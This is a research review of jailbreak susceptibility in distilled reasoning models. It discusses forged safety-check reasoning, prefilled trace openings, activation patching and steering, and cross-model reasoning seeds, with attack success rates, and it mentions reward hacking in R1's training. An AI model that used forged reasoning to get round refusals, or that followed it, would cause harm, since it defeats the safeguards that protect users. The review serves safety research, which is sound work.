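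Role confusion was stronger when the attack succeeded, which fits the theory. But a simpler measure, how far the model's attention shifts away from the original instruction, was better at identifying successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89. Role confusion may therefore be only part of what makes an attack succeed, or one of several signs of success. Gupta and Tembey did not test forged reasoning.

### Tests of the mechanism on GPT-OSS-20B

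Chen and colleagues studied a closely related attack, in which the prompt imitates a completed reasoning stage, including its markers. The full version succeeded 67% of the time, but only about 6% when the researchers left the forged check empty, so making the model skip its deliberation was not enough. Together with the absurd justifications, this suggests that the model needs a verdict to act on but hardly checks the reasons given for it.

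They then ran several tests on GPT-OSS-20B to find out why it accepts the forgery. In a replay control, they took reasoning the model had written for a harmless prompt and fed it back as user input, with the same tokens in the same positions. The next-token probabilities were identical to those in the original run, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has no way to tell an injected transition from its own. Identical tokens are guaranteed to have the same effect, because next-token probabilities don't depend on who wrote the earlier tokens. Someone who runs an open-weight model can reproduce the markers exactly and exploit this fully. Hosted services usually convert markers typed by a user into ordinary text, so the tokens are different. However, a forgery also differs from what the model would have written, so a model could in principle learn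 to detect it.

GPT-OSS-20B did not seem to detect the forgery. Chen and colleagues trained a probe that distinguished reasoning tokens from answer tokens with 99.8% accuracy. When they applied it at the end of the forged check, it gave a probability above 99% that the model was now in its answering state for each of the 20 test prompts.

Next, they used activation patching, which copies a model's internal activations from one run into another to see what those activations cause. For each of 50 harmful requests, they prepared one prompt with forged reasoning that favoured complying and one with forged reasoning that favoured refusing. Copying the activations at the reasoning tokens from the refusing run into the complying run flipped the outcome in all 50 cases. Patching a single early layer was enough, while the late layers had no separate effect.

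The paper's appendix describes the flip as going from refusal to compliance, but the run that received the new activations was the complying one, so the flip was presumably from compliance to refusal. The model also tended to refuse, with a probability of 81%, when the researchers set the activations at the reasoning tokens to zero. Some of the 50 flips may therefore have happened because patching removed the permission to comply, whether or not it supplied a verdict to refuse. In either case, the forged reasoning had made the model comply. Copying activations in the other direction would show more directly whether a forged permission can overturn a refusal.

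In the last test, Chen and colleagues injected incorrect reasoning about 20 factual questions unrelated to safety, in subjects such as geography, arithmetic and chemistry. The model gave the incorrect answer to 16 of them, though with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Still, a flaw in safety training probably does not explain why a model adopts false reasoning about arithmetic. The result agrees with Kwon's finding that prefilled text steers even base models.

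### What researchers have measured on distilled students

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI's models, which have unusually thorough training in safety deliberation. Ye and colleagues did not test any of the models DeepSeek distilled from R1, so applying the role-confusion explanation to those models is an inference that the few available measurements only partly support.

Chen and colleagues tested one distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On five sets of harmful requests, a forged safety check that appeared complete scored between 2% and 18%, far below its results on GPT-OSS-20B. A forged plan for the answer scored between 43% and 55%. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper does not make clear whether they are attack success rates or average harm scores. Three of the five figures for the forged check also match those for Qwen3-4B-Thinking in the same table to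 two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

The table also has no score for plain requests. This is a serious gap, because Jiang and colleagues found that the 7B student's responses to such requests were mostly unsafe. If the 8B student is similar, a score of 43% to 55% may be no higher than it would have been without forgery.

Jiang and colleagues produced SafeChain by training the same 8B student further on safe reasoning traces. In Chen and colleagues' tests, SafeChain complied with none of the plain requests, but with 97% of them after a forged finished check and 98% after a forged plan. So at least one model descended from R1 is highly vulnerable to forged reasoning. One explanation for the difference between SafeChain and the original student is that a forged check works best on a model that has learned to rely on such checks. The original student may seldom deliberate about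 safety in a way that determines its answer, which would leave an attacker little to imitate. But the original student's figures are in doubt, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

In a two-page AAAI student abstract, *Distractor-Based Jailbreaking Attacks in Language Models and Associated Changes in Chain-of-Thought Content*, Rowney and Ying (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on about 5,000 prompts that hid harmful AdvBench instructions among unrelated material. The model gave specific harmful help in about 7.5% of trials. In these cases, the word "ethical" appeared about three times per response in its reasoning trace, compared with 0.09 times for harmless requests. Rowney and Ying conclude that the model keeps some ability to recognise a malicious request even when it goes on to help.

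That would fit the probe evidence that students can detect harm without refusing. But some of the added material was about ethics, so the student may partly have been repeating words from the prompt. The prompts also contained no forged reasoning, and the abstract gives no success rate for the plain requests, so it can't show whether the 7B student accepts a forged verdict.

A student model may not be easier to deceive just because it is small. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested reworded forged reasoning against agents, and it succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on the stronger GPT models but only 44% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers attribute this to more capable models following a cleverly worded forgery more faithfully. However, none of these models is a distilled reasoning model, and a comparison across two model families can't isolate the effect of size.

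Role confusion also matters less to an attacker who runs the student on their own computer, because they can write directly into the trace. When a company hosts a student or uses one as an agent, outsiders control only the prompt or the web pages the model reads, so role confusion matters more.

### Whether copying a teacher's style makes forgery easier

A distilled student should pick up its teacher's style along with its methods, and *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) offers some evidence that it does. The researchers counted types of words in answers to AIME 2024 problems and found that a student trained on R1's traces closely resembled R1, especially in its logical connectors and human-sounding expressions. The problems were all mathematical, so the study doesn't show whether students also copy how R1 deliberates about safety.

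One hypothesis is that if models recognise their own reasoning by its style, and many students share the style of one public teacher, a forgery that imitates the teacher might work on all of them. An attacker could then prepare it once, without studying each student. A second hypothesis is that distillation makes a student rely more on its trace. Because DeepSeek filtered out incorrect solutions, a student rarely saw a trace whose conclusion it should have rejected.

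There are also reasons to expect a small effect. An attacker can read the traces of any open-weight model and imitate them directly, so a shared teacher saves some work but gives the attacker no new information. Ye and colleagues found that reasoning styles are already so similar across several model families that they could use one set of style examples for most of the models they attacked. R1's students also learned mainly from mathematics and code, where finished safety checks are probably rare. A student may have learned its teacher's general reasoning style without learning a recognisable form of safety verdict that an attacker could forge.

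To test directly whether distillation makes forgery easier, researchers could give the same forgeries, in the teacher's style and in ordinary prose, to a student and to a chat model built on the same starting model. If it does, the teacher's style should raise the success rate more in the student than in the chat model. The test would also need to include plain requests without a forgery, because if the student already complies with most of them, a forgery can't raise its success rate much.

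## How early distilled models settle on refusing or complying

A distilled model's choice between refusing and helping can depend on the first sentence of its reasoning trace, so an attacker may not need to forge a complete safety check. In shallow safety reasoning, the first sentence or so of the safety deliberation determines the outcome, and the model seldom revises it later, even if the trace goes on to discuss risks and ethics at length.

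The idea extends an earlier finding about chat models. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma and found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Other training can also affect later tokens. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and 100th tokens.

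A reasoning model can reconsider in its trace before it starts to answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether models use that opportunity.

### Fixing the trace and resampling the answer

The study used 1,946 distinct requests from five public sets, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For the first test, it added 500 borderline requests because GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of the others. Each of four models wrote five reasoning traces per request and five answers per trace, giving up to 25 answers per request. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 on the StrongREJECT scale.

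The test compares the standard deviation of the scores for all answers to a request with the standard deviation among answers that share a trace, averaged over the traces. In the paper's example, a request has two traces, and every answer scores 0 after the first and 1 after the second. The standard deviation is 0 within each trace but 0.5 over all the answers, so the trace accounts for all the variation. If the choice between refusing and complying were fixed before the reasoning began, the two standard deviations would be about equal.

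| Model | Mean score | Spread over all answers | Spread with the trace fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace cut the spread by about half in DeepSeek's two students, by 38% in Qwen3-8B and by 93% in GPT-OSS-20B.

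These averages overstate the effect, because a standard deviation computed from five answers tends to be smaller than one computed from 25. Suppose the trace made no difference and each answer independently had a 10% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scored 0. The expected standard deviation would be about 0.28 over 25 answers and 0.17 over five, which is also a drop of 38%. The Qwen3-8B average is therefore weak evidence by itself.

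Results for individual requests are more convincing evidence that the trace affects the answer. For both the student and the GPT-OSS model that Yamaguchi and colleagues examined further, at least 32 requests per model drew a mix of refusals and compliant answers overall, but answers that shared a trace almost always agreed. If the trace had no effect, five answers to an evenly split request would all agree about one time in 16, and this would happen for five traces in a row about once in a million.

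An experiment on the 8B student's activations also supports a causal role for the trace. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, used activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations in a chosen direction, to push the student from refusing to complying. Steering reversed 39% of refusals with the original trace in place and 70% with it removed. When the student rewrote its trace under steering, 94% of refusals reversed, and the rewritten trace alone kept 48% of that effect after the steering stopped. The trace can therefore preserve a refusal under steering, and a compliant trace can sustain compliance after steering ends.

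### Resampling one sentence at a time

To find where in the trace the outcome settles, Yamaguchi and colleagues split traces into sentences. They kept none of the trace, then its first sentence, then its first two, and so on. From each point, the model wrote the rest of the trace and an answer ten times. The outcome is still open at that point if the ten answers' scores vary widely, and has settled if they match.

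They did this for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, with 32 requests each. They chose requests whose outcomes varied widely overall (a spread of at least 0.43) but hardly at all once the trace was fixed (at most 0.03). With five traces, this usually means that two led to one outcome and three to the other. Requests that a model always refuses or always answers can't meet these conditions, so the results describe the cases where the trace matters most and are little evidence about typical ones.

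In the student, the spread fell sharply near the start of the trace, in many cases right after the first sentence, and stayed low. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually over the whole trace.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may contribute to this contrast, because a student that imitates traces could learn to write text that looks like deliberation but only partly works as deliberation. They add that the models differ in size. GPT-OSS-20B's training in safety deliberation could also cause the difference, whether or not the other model is distilled.

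The requests also differ, because each model was tested on requests that it sometimes refused and sometimes complied with. Most of the examples listed for the student are plainly harmful, such as a request for help with identity theft, while those listed for GPT-OSS-20B are closer to borderline, such as a request for a social media post arguing for a ban on surrogacy. Borderline requests give a model more to weigh, so any model might settle later when responding to them.

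The researchers then took opening sentences from the student's own traces and forced the student to begin with each one 15 times. For the identity-theft request, two openings with similar meanings led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The main difference was that the subject seemed to be a question the model was working out for itself in the first opening and one another person had asked in the second.

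The paper lists 28 such openings for six requests. Sixteen had an average score of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, so they nearly determined the outcome. The other twelve averaged between 0.11 and 0.87, which left the outcome less certain. Even on requests chosen to show the effect, the first sentence often but not always decides the outcome.

The pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has the same teacher but a different starting model. The two identity-theft openings scored 1.00 and 0.13 on this model. Across all 28 openings, the two students' average scores correlated at about 0.95, although the 7B student tended to comply more.

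Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students inherited these associations from R1. They did not test R1 itself or try the 7B student's openings on the 8B student. Testing a model with a different teacher would have been even more useful, because any language model might refuse more often after describing a harmful request as someone else's, in which case the agreement between the two students would have little to do with their teacher.

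### Whether other evidence points to the same moment

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SafeKey*, place the decisive point slightly later. They read 30 responses by the same 8B student to harmful requests. Every trace began by restating the request, and in 86.7% of them the next sentence indicated whether the full response would be safe. This is compatible with the resampling results if the wording of the restatement makes one kind of next sentence more likely. But the sample is small, and they didn't intervene on the traces. In some traces the student raised safety at the beginning and answered the request anyway, so an early mention of danger doesn't mean the model has settled on refusing.

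The first word of the reasoning trace also affects whether the student refuses, although it is a poor predictor of the outcome. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the vast majority of traces from DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students open with an agreeable word, including traces that end in refusal. Forcing a single safety-related token at the start cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7B student and from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8B student. Phrases of up to eight tokens were not consistently better than a single token.

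They also measured a refusal signal in the students' activations and compared it with chat models from the same families. The students' signal fell relative to the chat models' at the first generated token, though much less in the 7B student than in the 8B and 14B students. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Yin and colleagues, who used a probe and found that refusal persisted through the trace and dropped just before the answer in two of the same students. The two studies extracted their signals differently, and at least one signal may reflect the harmful subject more than the model's choice to refuse or comply. Resampling avoids this problem because it measures what the model does next.

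A more serious challenge to the contrast between students and other models comes from Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning on harmful and harmless requests. They cut each trace off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length and sampled eight answers from each cut. If q is the share of these answers that refuse, their measure of variation is

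4q(1 − q)

This measure is 1 when the answers split evenly between refusing and complying, and 0 when they all agree. It averaged below 0.2 for all four models after 20% of the trace. A prefix from which 95% of answers refuse would score 0.19. A probe on the first token of the trace also predicted the outcome. Given one harmful request that the model refused and one that it complied with, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model.

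On this evidence, GPT-OSS-20B also settles early, but the two studies tested different things. Ri and colleagues did not select high-variance requests, so their averages include many that a model would refuse or answer every time. They also made the model answer right after the cut, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues let it continue reasoning. A model might consistently refuse when stopped at 20% and consistently comply when allowed to finish, yet the variation measure would be zero at both points.

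Ri and colleagues partly address this by also testing places where the trace switched between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. Between 71% and 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the answer. Early settling is therefore probably common among reasoning models, and GPT-OSS-20B's gradual pattern may hold only for the small share of requests that it sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with.

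Models probably take longer to settle on refusing or complying when they have more to weigh. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) studied agents that came across instructions hidden in outside text. The agents often discussed the instructions early in their traces but settled later on whether to obey. When the hidden text was openly presented as an override, the outcome was largely settled before the reasoning began. The study did not causally test whether having more to weigh delays the decision.

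### Seeding one student with another's reasoning

If the beginning of a trace has so much influence, a safe student should become less safe when it continues an unsafe student's reasoning. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, before introducing their training method, RECAP. They ran the 313 StrongREJECT requests on five of DeepSeek's students and on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. They then made every model continue from the first 200 words of the traces written by the least safe student (1.5B) and by the safest (32B). GPT-4o judged only the final answers. The table gives the safety scores.

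| Model | No seed | Seed from 1.5B student | Seed from 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14.0 | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.9 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 95.2 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

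When the 32B student continued from the 1.5B student's reasoning, its safety score fell from 72.2 to 35.1. When the 1.5B student continued from the 32B student's reasoning, its score rose from 14.0 to 51.1. Each student's score hardly changed when it continued from its own earlier reasoning, so the content of the reasoning matters more than the interruption.

In absolute terms, the unsafe and safe seeds had effects of about the same size. The four students other than the smallest lost 21 points on average from the unsafe seed, and the four given the 32B student's reasoning gained 20. Peng and colleagues summarise these results as relative changes, with an average loss of 36.4% and an average gain of 91.7%, which makes good reasoning look far more powerful than bad. The smallest student raised the average gain because its score started so low that it rose by 265%.

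Qwen3-4B became less safe under both seeds, which makes sense because even the safest of DeepSeek's distilled models is less safe than Qwen3-4B. Whenever one model continued another's reasoning, the resulting score was between the two models' own scores.

The seeds only partly determined the outcome. Starting from the same 200 words written by the 1.5B student, the 14B student gave safe answers 47.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the 1.5B student itself. A model's own tendencies can therefore affect its answer well after the first sentence. StrongREJECT also includes many requests for which the trace probably doesn't affect whether a student refuses or complies, unlike the 32 that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected.

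The same thing happens outside safety. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, reasoning from the 1.5B student lowered the 32B student's accuracy from 89.8% to 82.8%. The two students were originally 12 points apart, so the seed closed 58% of the gap between them, compared with 64% in the safety test. The proportions are also similar for the 8B and 14B students, though not for the 7B one. This suggests that most of the effect isn't specific to safety.

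### Why injected reasoning failed on three frontier models

These results seem to conflict with those of Brůna and colleagues, whose injected reasoning had almost no effect on three frontier models unless they also forced the start of the answer. Both groups judged only final answers, so scoring doesn't explain the difference. The null result also doesn't hold for injected reasoning in general. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), hints placed in the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models on harmless tasks reduced the share of answers containing a particular element by 73 to 92 percentage points, from over 99%.

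One possible reason is that Peng and colleagues' seeds usually stopped partway through a line of thought, while the injected plans were finished. Brůna and colleagues had also added a closing sentence to discourage further reasoning. But a finished trace can also lower safety scores. Peng and colleagues replaced the entire trace of two students that they had trained further with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the models had to answer at once. The 8B student's safety score was 96.8 without a seed, 79.2 with a partial one and 70.3 with the whole trace replaced. The 14B student's scores were 99.0, 80.5 and 73.5. These results don't isolate the effect of finishing, because replacing the whole trace also removes any chance to reconsider.

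Length is a less likely explanation, because the imitation reasoning in the Huawei study was short and still had a large effect on some commercial models. However, no study has varied only the length of a harmful seed.

Training probably matters more. Brůna and colleagues note that Anthropic says it evaluates susceptibility to prefilling, and a developer that measures this weakness is more likely to train against it. The source of the text may also contribute. Brůna and colleagues took their plans from an older chat model, whose style probably differed from the tested models' reasoning, whereas Peng and colleagues mostly seeded students with text from other students of the same teacher.

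A simpler possibility is that frontier models comply so rarely to begin with that the same effect is hard to detect. The unsafe seed multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer by about 5 for the 32B student and 6 for Qwen3-4B. If a frontier model complied with 0.1% of requests, multiplying its odds by 6 would raise this only to about 0.6%, and a test of 100 requests would more likely than not produce no successes. A low starting rate can't be the whole explanation, since the Huawei study's text worked on models that rarely complied without it, but it does mean that a test with no successes doesn't show that the injected reasoning had no influence.

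No study separates these explanations. To do so, researchers would have to give student models and frontier models the same requests and the same reasoning, and independently vary the reasoning's length, whether it is finished, and which model wrote it. They would also need enough attempts per request to detect changes well below 1%.

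## What distillation passes on and what it leaves out

A distilled student might refuse harmful requests less reliably than its teacher for several reasons. It may not have received the teacher's safety training, or it may have lost refusals that its starting model had. It may also have kept unsafe behaviour from the starting model, or magnified flaws in the teacher's responses. These causes can overlap, but they need different remedies, and only some would make a student especially sensitive to text inserted into its reasoning trace.

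### The safety stage that DeepSeek's students missed

R1's last training stage rewarded safe responses. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled as safe or unsafe, and trained a reward model on them to score new responses. DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the final answer alone, but safety on the trace and the answer together. It used the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without improving.

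DeepSeek documents no such stage for the students, and the version of R1 that generated their reasoning examples had not been through it either. The non-reasoning examples may include some refusals, but DeepSeek doesn't list safety among their subjects.

Dev3, an intermediate version of R1, is in effect a full-size student, because DeepSeek produced it by fine-tuning a 671-billion-parameter base model on the same examples that the students got. The last stage of training then turned Dev3 into R1. Accuracy on AIME 2024 hardly changed (78.1% to 79.8%), but the score on ArenaHard, a test of which responses a judge prefers, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. So the last stage mostly changed the kind of behaviour that reward models score, and the students had no equivalent training. Testing the safety of both Dev3 and R1 would make a nearly ideal comparison, but DeepSeek's comparison of the two includes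 no safety test.

It is also unclear how much safety the students missed, because R1 itself is not very safe. On DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 test questions, with no outside filter, R1 gave unsafe responses 25.2% of the time, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 22.0% for GPT-4o. R1 might have been far less safe without the last stage, but only Dev3's rate of unsafe responses could show that.

### Why imitation differs from reward

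In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to predict each token from the preceding text in a training example. It therefore practices continuing good beginnings, but not its own bad ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses itself, so its own mistakes affect the training.

DeepSeek's method samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

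Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a harmful request. Twelve are safe and get a reward of 1, and four are unsafe and get 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each safe response has an A of 0.58 and each unsafe one has an A of −1.73. Training then strongly reduces the likelihood of the four unsafe responses, wherever in the trace each went wrong. Supervised fine-tuning can also make unsafe text less likely, but it does so directly only in contexts that occur in its training examples.

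Imitation can still teach a student to refuse if the examples contain refusals. Training on safe traces, for example, taught SafeChain to refuse plain harmful requests. The lack of safety examples may therefore have mattered more for DeepSeek's students than the lack of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also leaves a gap, because a model that almost never begins its trace by complying gets little training on how to continue when an attacker supplies such a beginning.

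### How training on mathematics can weaken refusals

A student model can lose some of its starting model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even if the new training data are harmless. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open models on mathematics problems and tested them on harmful requests before and after. GPT-4.1 scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful.

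The average share of harmful responses rose by about 1 percentage point after training on either plain arithmetic or MATH500, and by about 5 points after training on GSM8K, a set of multi-step word problems. The researchers attribute the larger rise to GSM8K being harder. This is doubtful, since MATH500 draws on competition problems and is usually considered harder. After GSM8K, the share changed by less than a point in four of the eight models but rose by 14 points in Mixtral-8x7B.

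A control experiment makes it unlikely that mathematical text is harmful by itself. When the researchers trained the models only to copy parts of the same problems, the harmful share fell by 0.05 points, compared with a rise of 5.27 points when they trained with reasoning.

The type of reasoning mattered more than whether the training data included any. Yan and colleagues identified habits they call effort-minimising, such as trying to confirm a first answer without re-examining it. They had another model rewrite long GSM8K solutions either to include these habits or to remove them. Training on solutions with the habits increased harmful responses in all eight models, by 0.3 to 36 points. Training on solutions without them reduced harmful responses in five models, although Mixtral's again rose sharply, by 29 points.

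To identify neurons involved in refusing, the researchers compared activations on harmful requests with activations on rewordings that made the models refuse, and selected the neurons most active during refusal. Setting these neurons to zero raised the share of harmful responses by 13 points on average, while doing the same to random neurons lowered it by 2. Accuracy in mathematics fell by 18 points when the selected neurons were set to zero, compared with 7 for random neurons. Refusal and mathematics therefore seem to rely partly on the same neurons, so training that adjusts them for mathematics could disturb refusals.

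Yan and colleagues then measured this overlap during training. Let S be the average fall in these neurons' activity on harmful requests, and M the average rise on mathematics problems, both normalised. Their score is the harmonic mean

2SM / (S + M)

which is high only if both changes are large. With S = 0.8 and M = 0.2, for example, it is 0.32, although the ordinary average is 0.5. Across four models, the score's correlation with the increase in harmful responses averaged 0.65, against 0.06 when the researchers used random neurons. This is suggestive but not strong evidence. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.89 between models, and the Qwen3-4B result rests on eight checkpoints from a single training run, during which many quantities drift in the same direction.

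Erosion of refusal training is a poor explanation for most of DeepSeek's distilled models, because only the 70B model had much of that training to lose. R1's traces may also resemble the harmless versions of the GSM8K solutions more than the damaging ones. Words such as "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which suggests frequent rechecking, at least in mathematics. Erosion is more plausible when a developer adds reasoning to a finished chat model.

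### Seven teachers and six students

A student may also behave unsafely because it keeps some of its starting model's behavior after distillation. The main evidence comes from *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), which tested all 42 pairings of seven teachers and six students. Six of the teachers were DeepSeek's distilled models, and the seventh was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family. The students were chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

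Unlike DeepSeek, Pathmanathan and Huang distilled reasoning about safety. They gave each teacher prompts from a 41,000-prompt safety set along with the relevant safety policy, and the teacher wrote a trace that applied the policy, then an answer. They dropped responses that a safety classifier rejected, removed the policy from the prompts, and fine-tuned the students on the remaining examples. They later used the same classifier to evaluate the students, which probably inflates the students' results somewhat.

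Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, but they didn't reliably produce safer students. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT, averaged over the six students, along with the 14B student's accuracy on GSM8K.

| Teacher | Students' average | Lowest and highest student | 14B student on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13.6% | 9.9% to 16.6% | 44.2% |
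| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.3% | 14.6% to 22.0% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.4% | 4.4% to 30.5% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16.6% | 10.8% to 35.1% | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 18.1% | 12.1% to 28.1% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 22.7% | 14.0% to 45.0% | 84.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 41.5% | 20.4% to 57.5% | 67.8% |

The smallest teacher had the safest students on average, but part of their apparent safety may reflect lower ability, since the 14B student solved only half as many GSM8K problems as it did with the 32B teacher. Safety also varied between students of the same teacher. With the 8B teacher, the attack success rate was 4.4% for the 14B Qwen student and 30.5% for the 1B Gemma student. The high rates under QwQ-32B may be due to the researchers' 2,048-token cap on responses, because a student that had learned to write very long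 traces could reach the cap before it refused.

Distillation nonetheless made most of the students safer. Five of the six have StrongREJECT figures from before the training, and the rate fell in 29 of their 35 pairings. (The earlier figures for the 7B and 14B students are identical, which may be a copying error.) Against an attacker who revised the request over several rounds, the attack success rate also fell, from 68% to 18% for the 7B Qwen student and from 88% to 68% for the 1B Llama student. These results support the view that imitation can teach refusal when the traces are about safety.

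The remaining failures often depended on chance. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses per prompt, the model responded safely more than half the time to many prompts whose first response was unsafe. This is compatible with compliance being determined early in the student model's reasoning trace, because each new trace can begin differently.

### Comparing a response with the starting model

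Pathmanathan and Huang suspected that the unsafe responses were remnants of the starting model. To test this, they measured how differently the student and its starting model would have continued the text at each point in a response. At one position, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the student's next-token probabilities P and the starting model's probabilities Q is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

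where the sum runs over all possible next tokens v. It is zero if the two models agree exactly. If the student gives a refusing word 90% and a compliant word 10%, while the starting model gives each 50%, it is

0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

with natural logarithms. The researchers averaged this over all L positions in the prompt and response:

(1/L) Σₗ D(Pₗ ‖ Qₗ)

The student's average disagreement with its starting model was lower for unsafe responses, so it was behaving more like that model when it wrote them. But the averages for safe and unsafe responses overlapped considerably, partly because most tokens have little to do with safety. If the two models disagree by 0.37 at ten positions out of a thousand and agree at all the others, the average is only 0.0037.

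The second measure avoids averaging over tokens. Both models process the same prompt and response, and the researchers take each model's activations at the last token, h for the student and g for the starting model. They then compute the cosine similarity

h · g / (‖h‖ ‖g‖)

which is 1 if the two activations point in the same direction and smaller the more they diverge. Unsafe responses had higher similarity, and the separation was clearer than with the first measure.

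This suggests a simple safeguard in which the student writes eight responses and the system returns the one with the lowest similarity to the starting model. The method needs no outside judge, but it requires running both models. Pathmanathan and Huang tested it on StrongREJECT and on two sets of prompts that already contain jailbreaks, DAN and WildJailbreak. The table shows average changes relative to a single response, so a fall of 35% would take an attack success rate from 20% to 13%. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

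| Rule for choosing one of eight responses | Attack success, range over three sets | GSM8K accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.3% to +2.6% | −1.6% | −1.0% |
| Highest confidence in its own tokens | +46.2% to +87.2% | +6.0% | −5.8% |
| Highest average divergence | −17.0% to −31.9% | −29.8% | −36.4% |
| Lowest similarity of activations | −28.2% to −35.4% | −7.6% | −11.4% |

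Choosing by activations worked best overall, and after further reinforcement learning it still reduced attack success by 21.9% to 48.0%. These figures are based on the twelfth layer of every model. Picking the best layer for each model and test gives larger reductions, but these are only an upper bound because the choice relies on the test results.

Some teacher-student pairs had bad results that the averages don't show. For the 14B student taught by DeepSeek's 14B model, the method cut StrongREJECT attack success from 11.8% to 1.5%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 59.8% to 43.4%. For the 7B student taught by the 8B model, attack success rose from 22.6% to 31.9%.

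Pathmanathan and Huang also tried the method on ordinary chat models, using each model's base version as the starting model. It changed attack success by no more than 2.3%. They conclude that the variation between safe and unsafe responses may be a by-product of teaching a model to reason, and that the unsafe responses come from the starting model.

Closeness to the starting model doesn't prove that the behaviour came from there, however. A refusal that works through a safety policy is a new kind of text for these students, while a harmful answer looks much like any other helpful answer. The measures may therefore be detecting the new style of reasoning, wherever the unsafe answers came from. The drop in MMLU accuracy fits this reading, because favouring responses unlike the starting model's would also discard good ordinary answers. The starting models were also chat models, and four of the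 five with figures gave unsafe responses to no more than 30% of StrongREJECT requests, so students that resembled those four should have refused most of the requests. Inheritance from the starting model would be a more convincing explanation if the students had failed on the same requests as their starting models, but the averages can't show whether they did.

If this account also applies to DeepSeek's distilled models, their training probably replaced even less of their original behaviour towards harmful requests, because it was mostly mathematics and code. Five of them began as base models, which simply continued whatever text came before.

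### Whether students magnify their teacher's flaws

Even a fairly safe teacher makes some mistakes, and a student might learn these and make them more often. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest this as one explanation for the surprising result in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. Hoping to improve safety in many languages at once, they fine-tuned three chat models on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages. They then tested the models on 3,150 other prompts, in a partly different set of ten languages. The table gives attack success rates.

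| Model | Before | After training on all responses | After training on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

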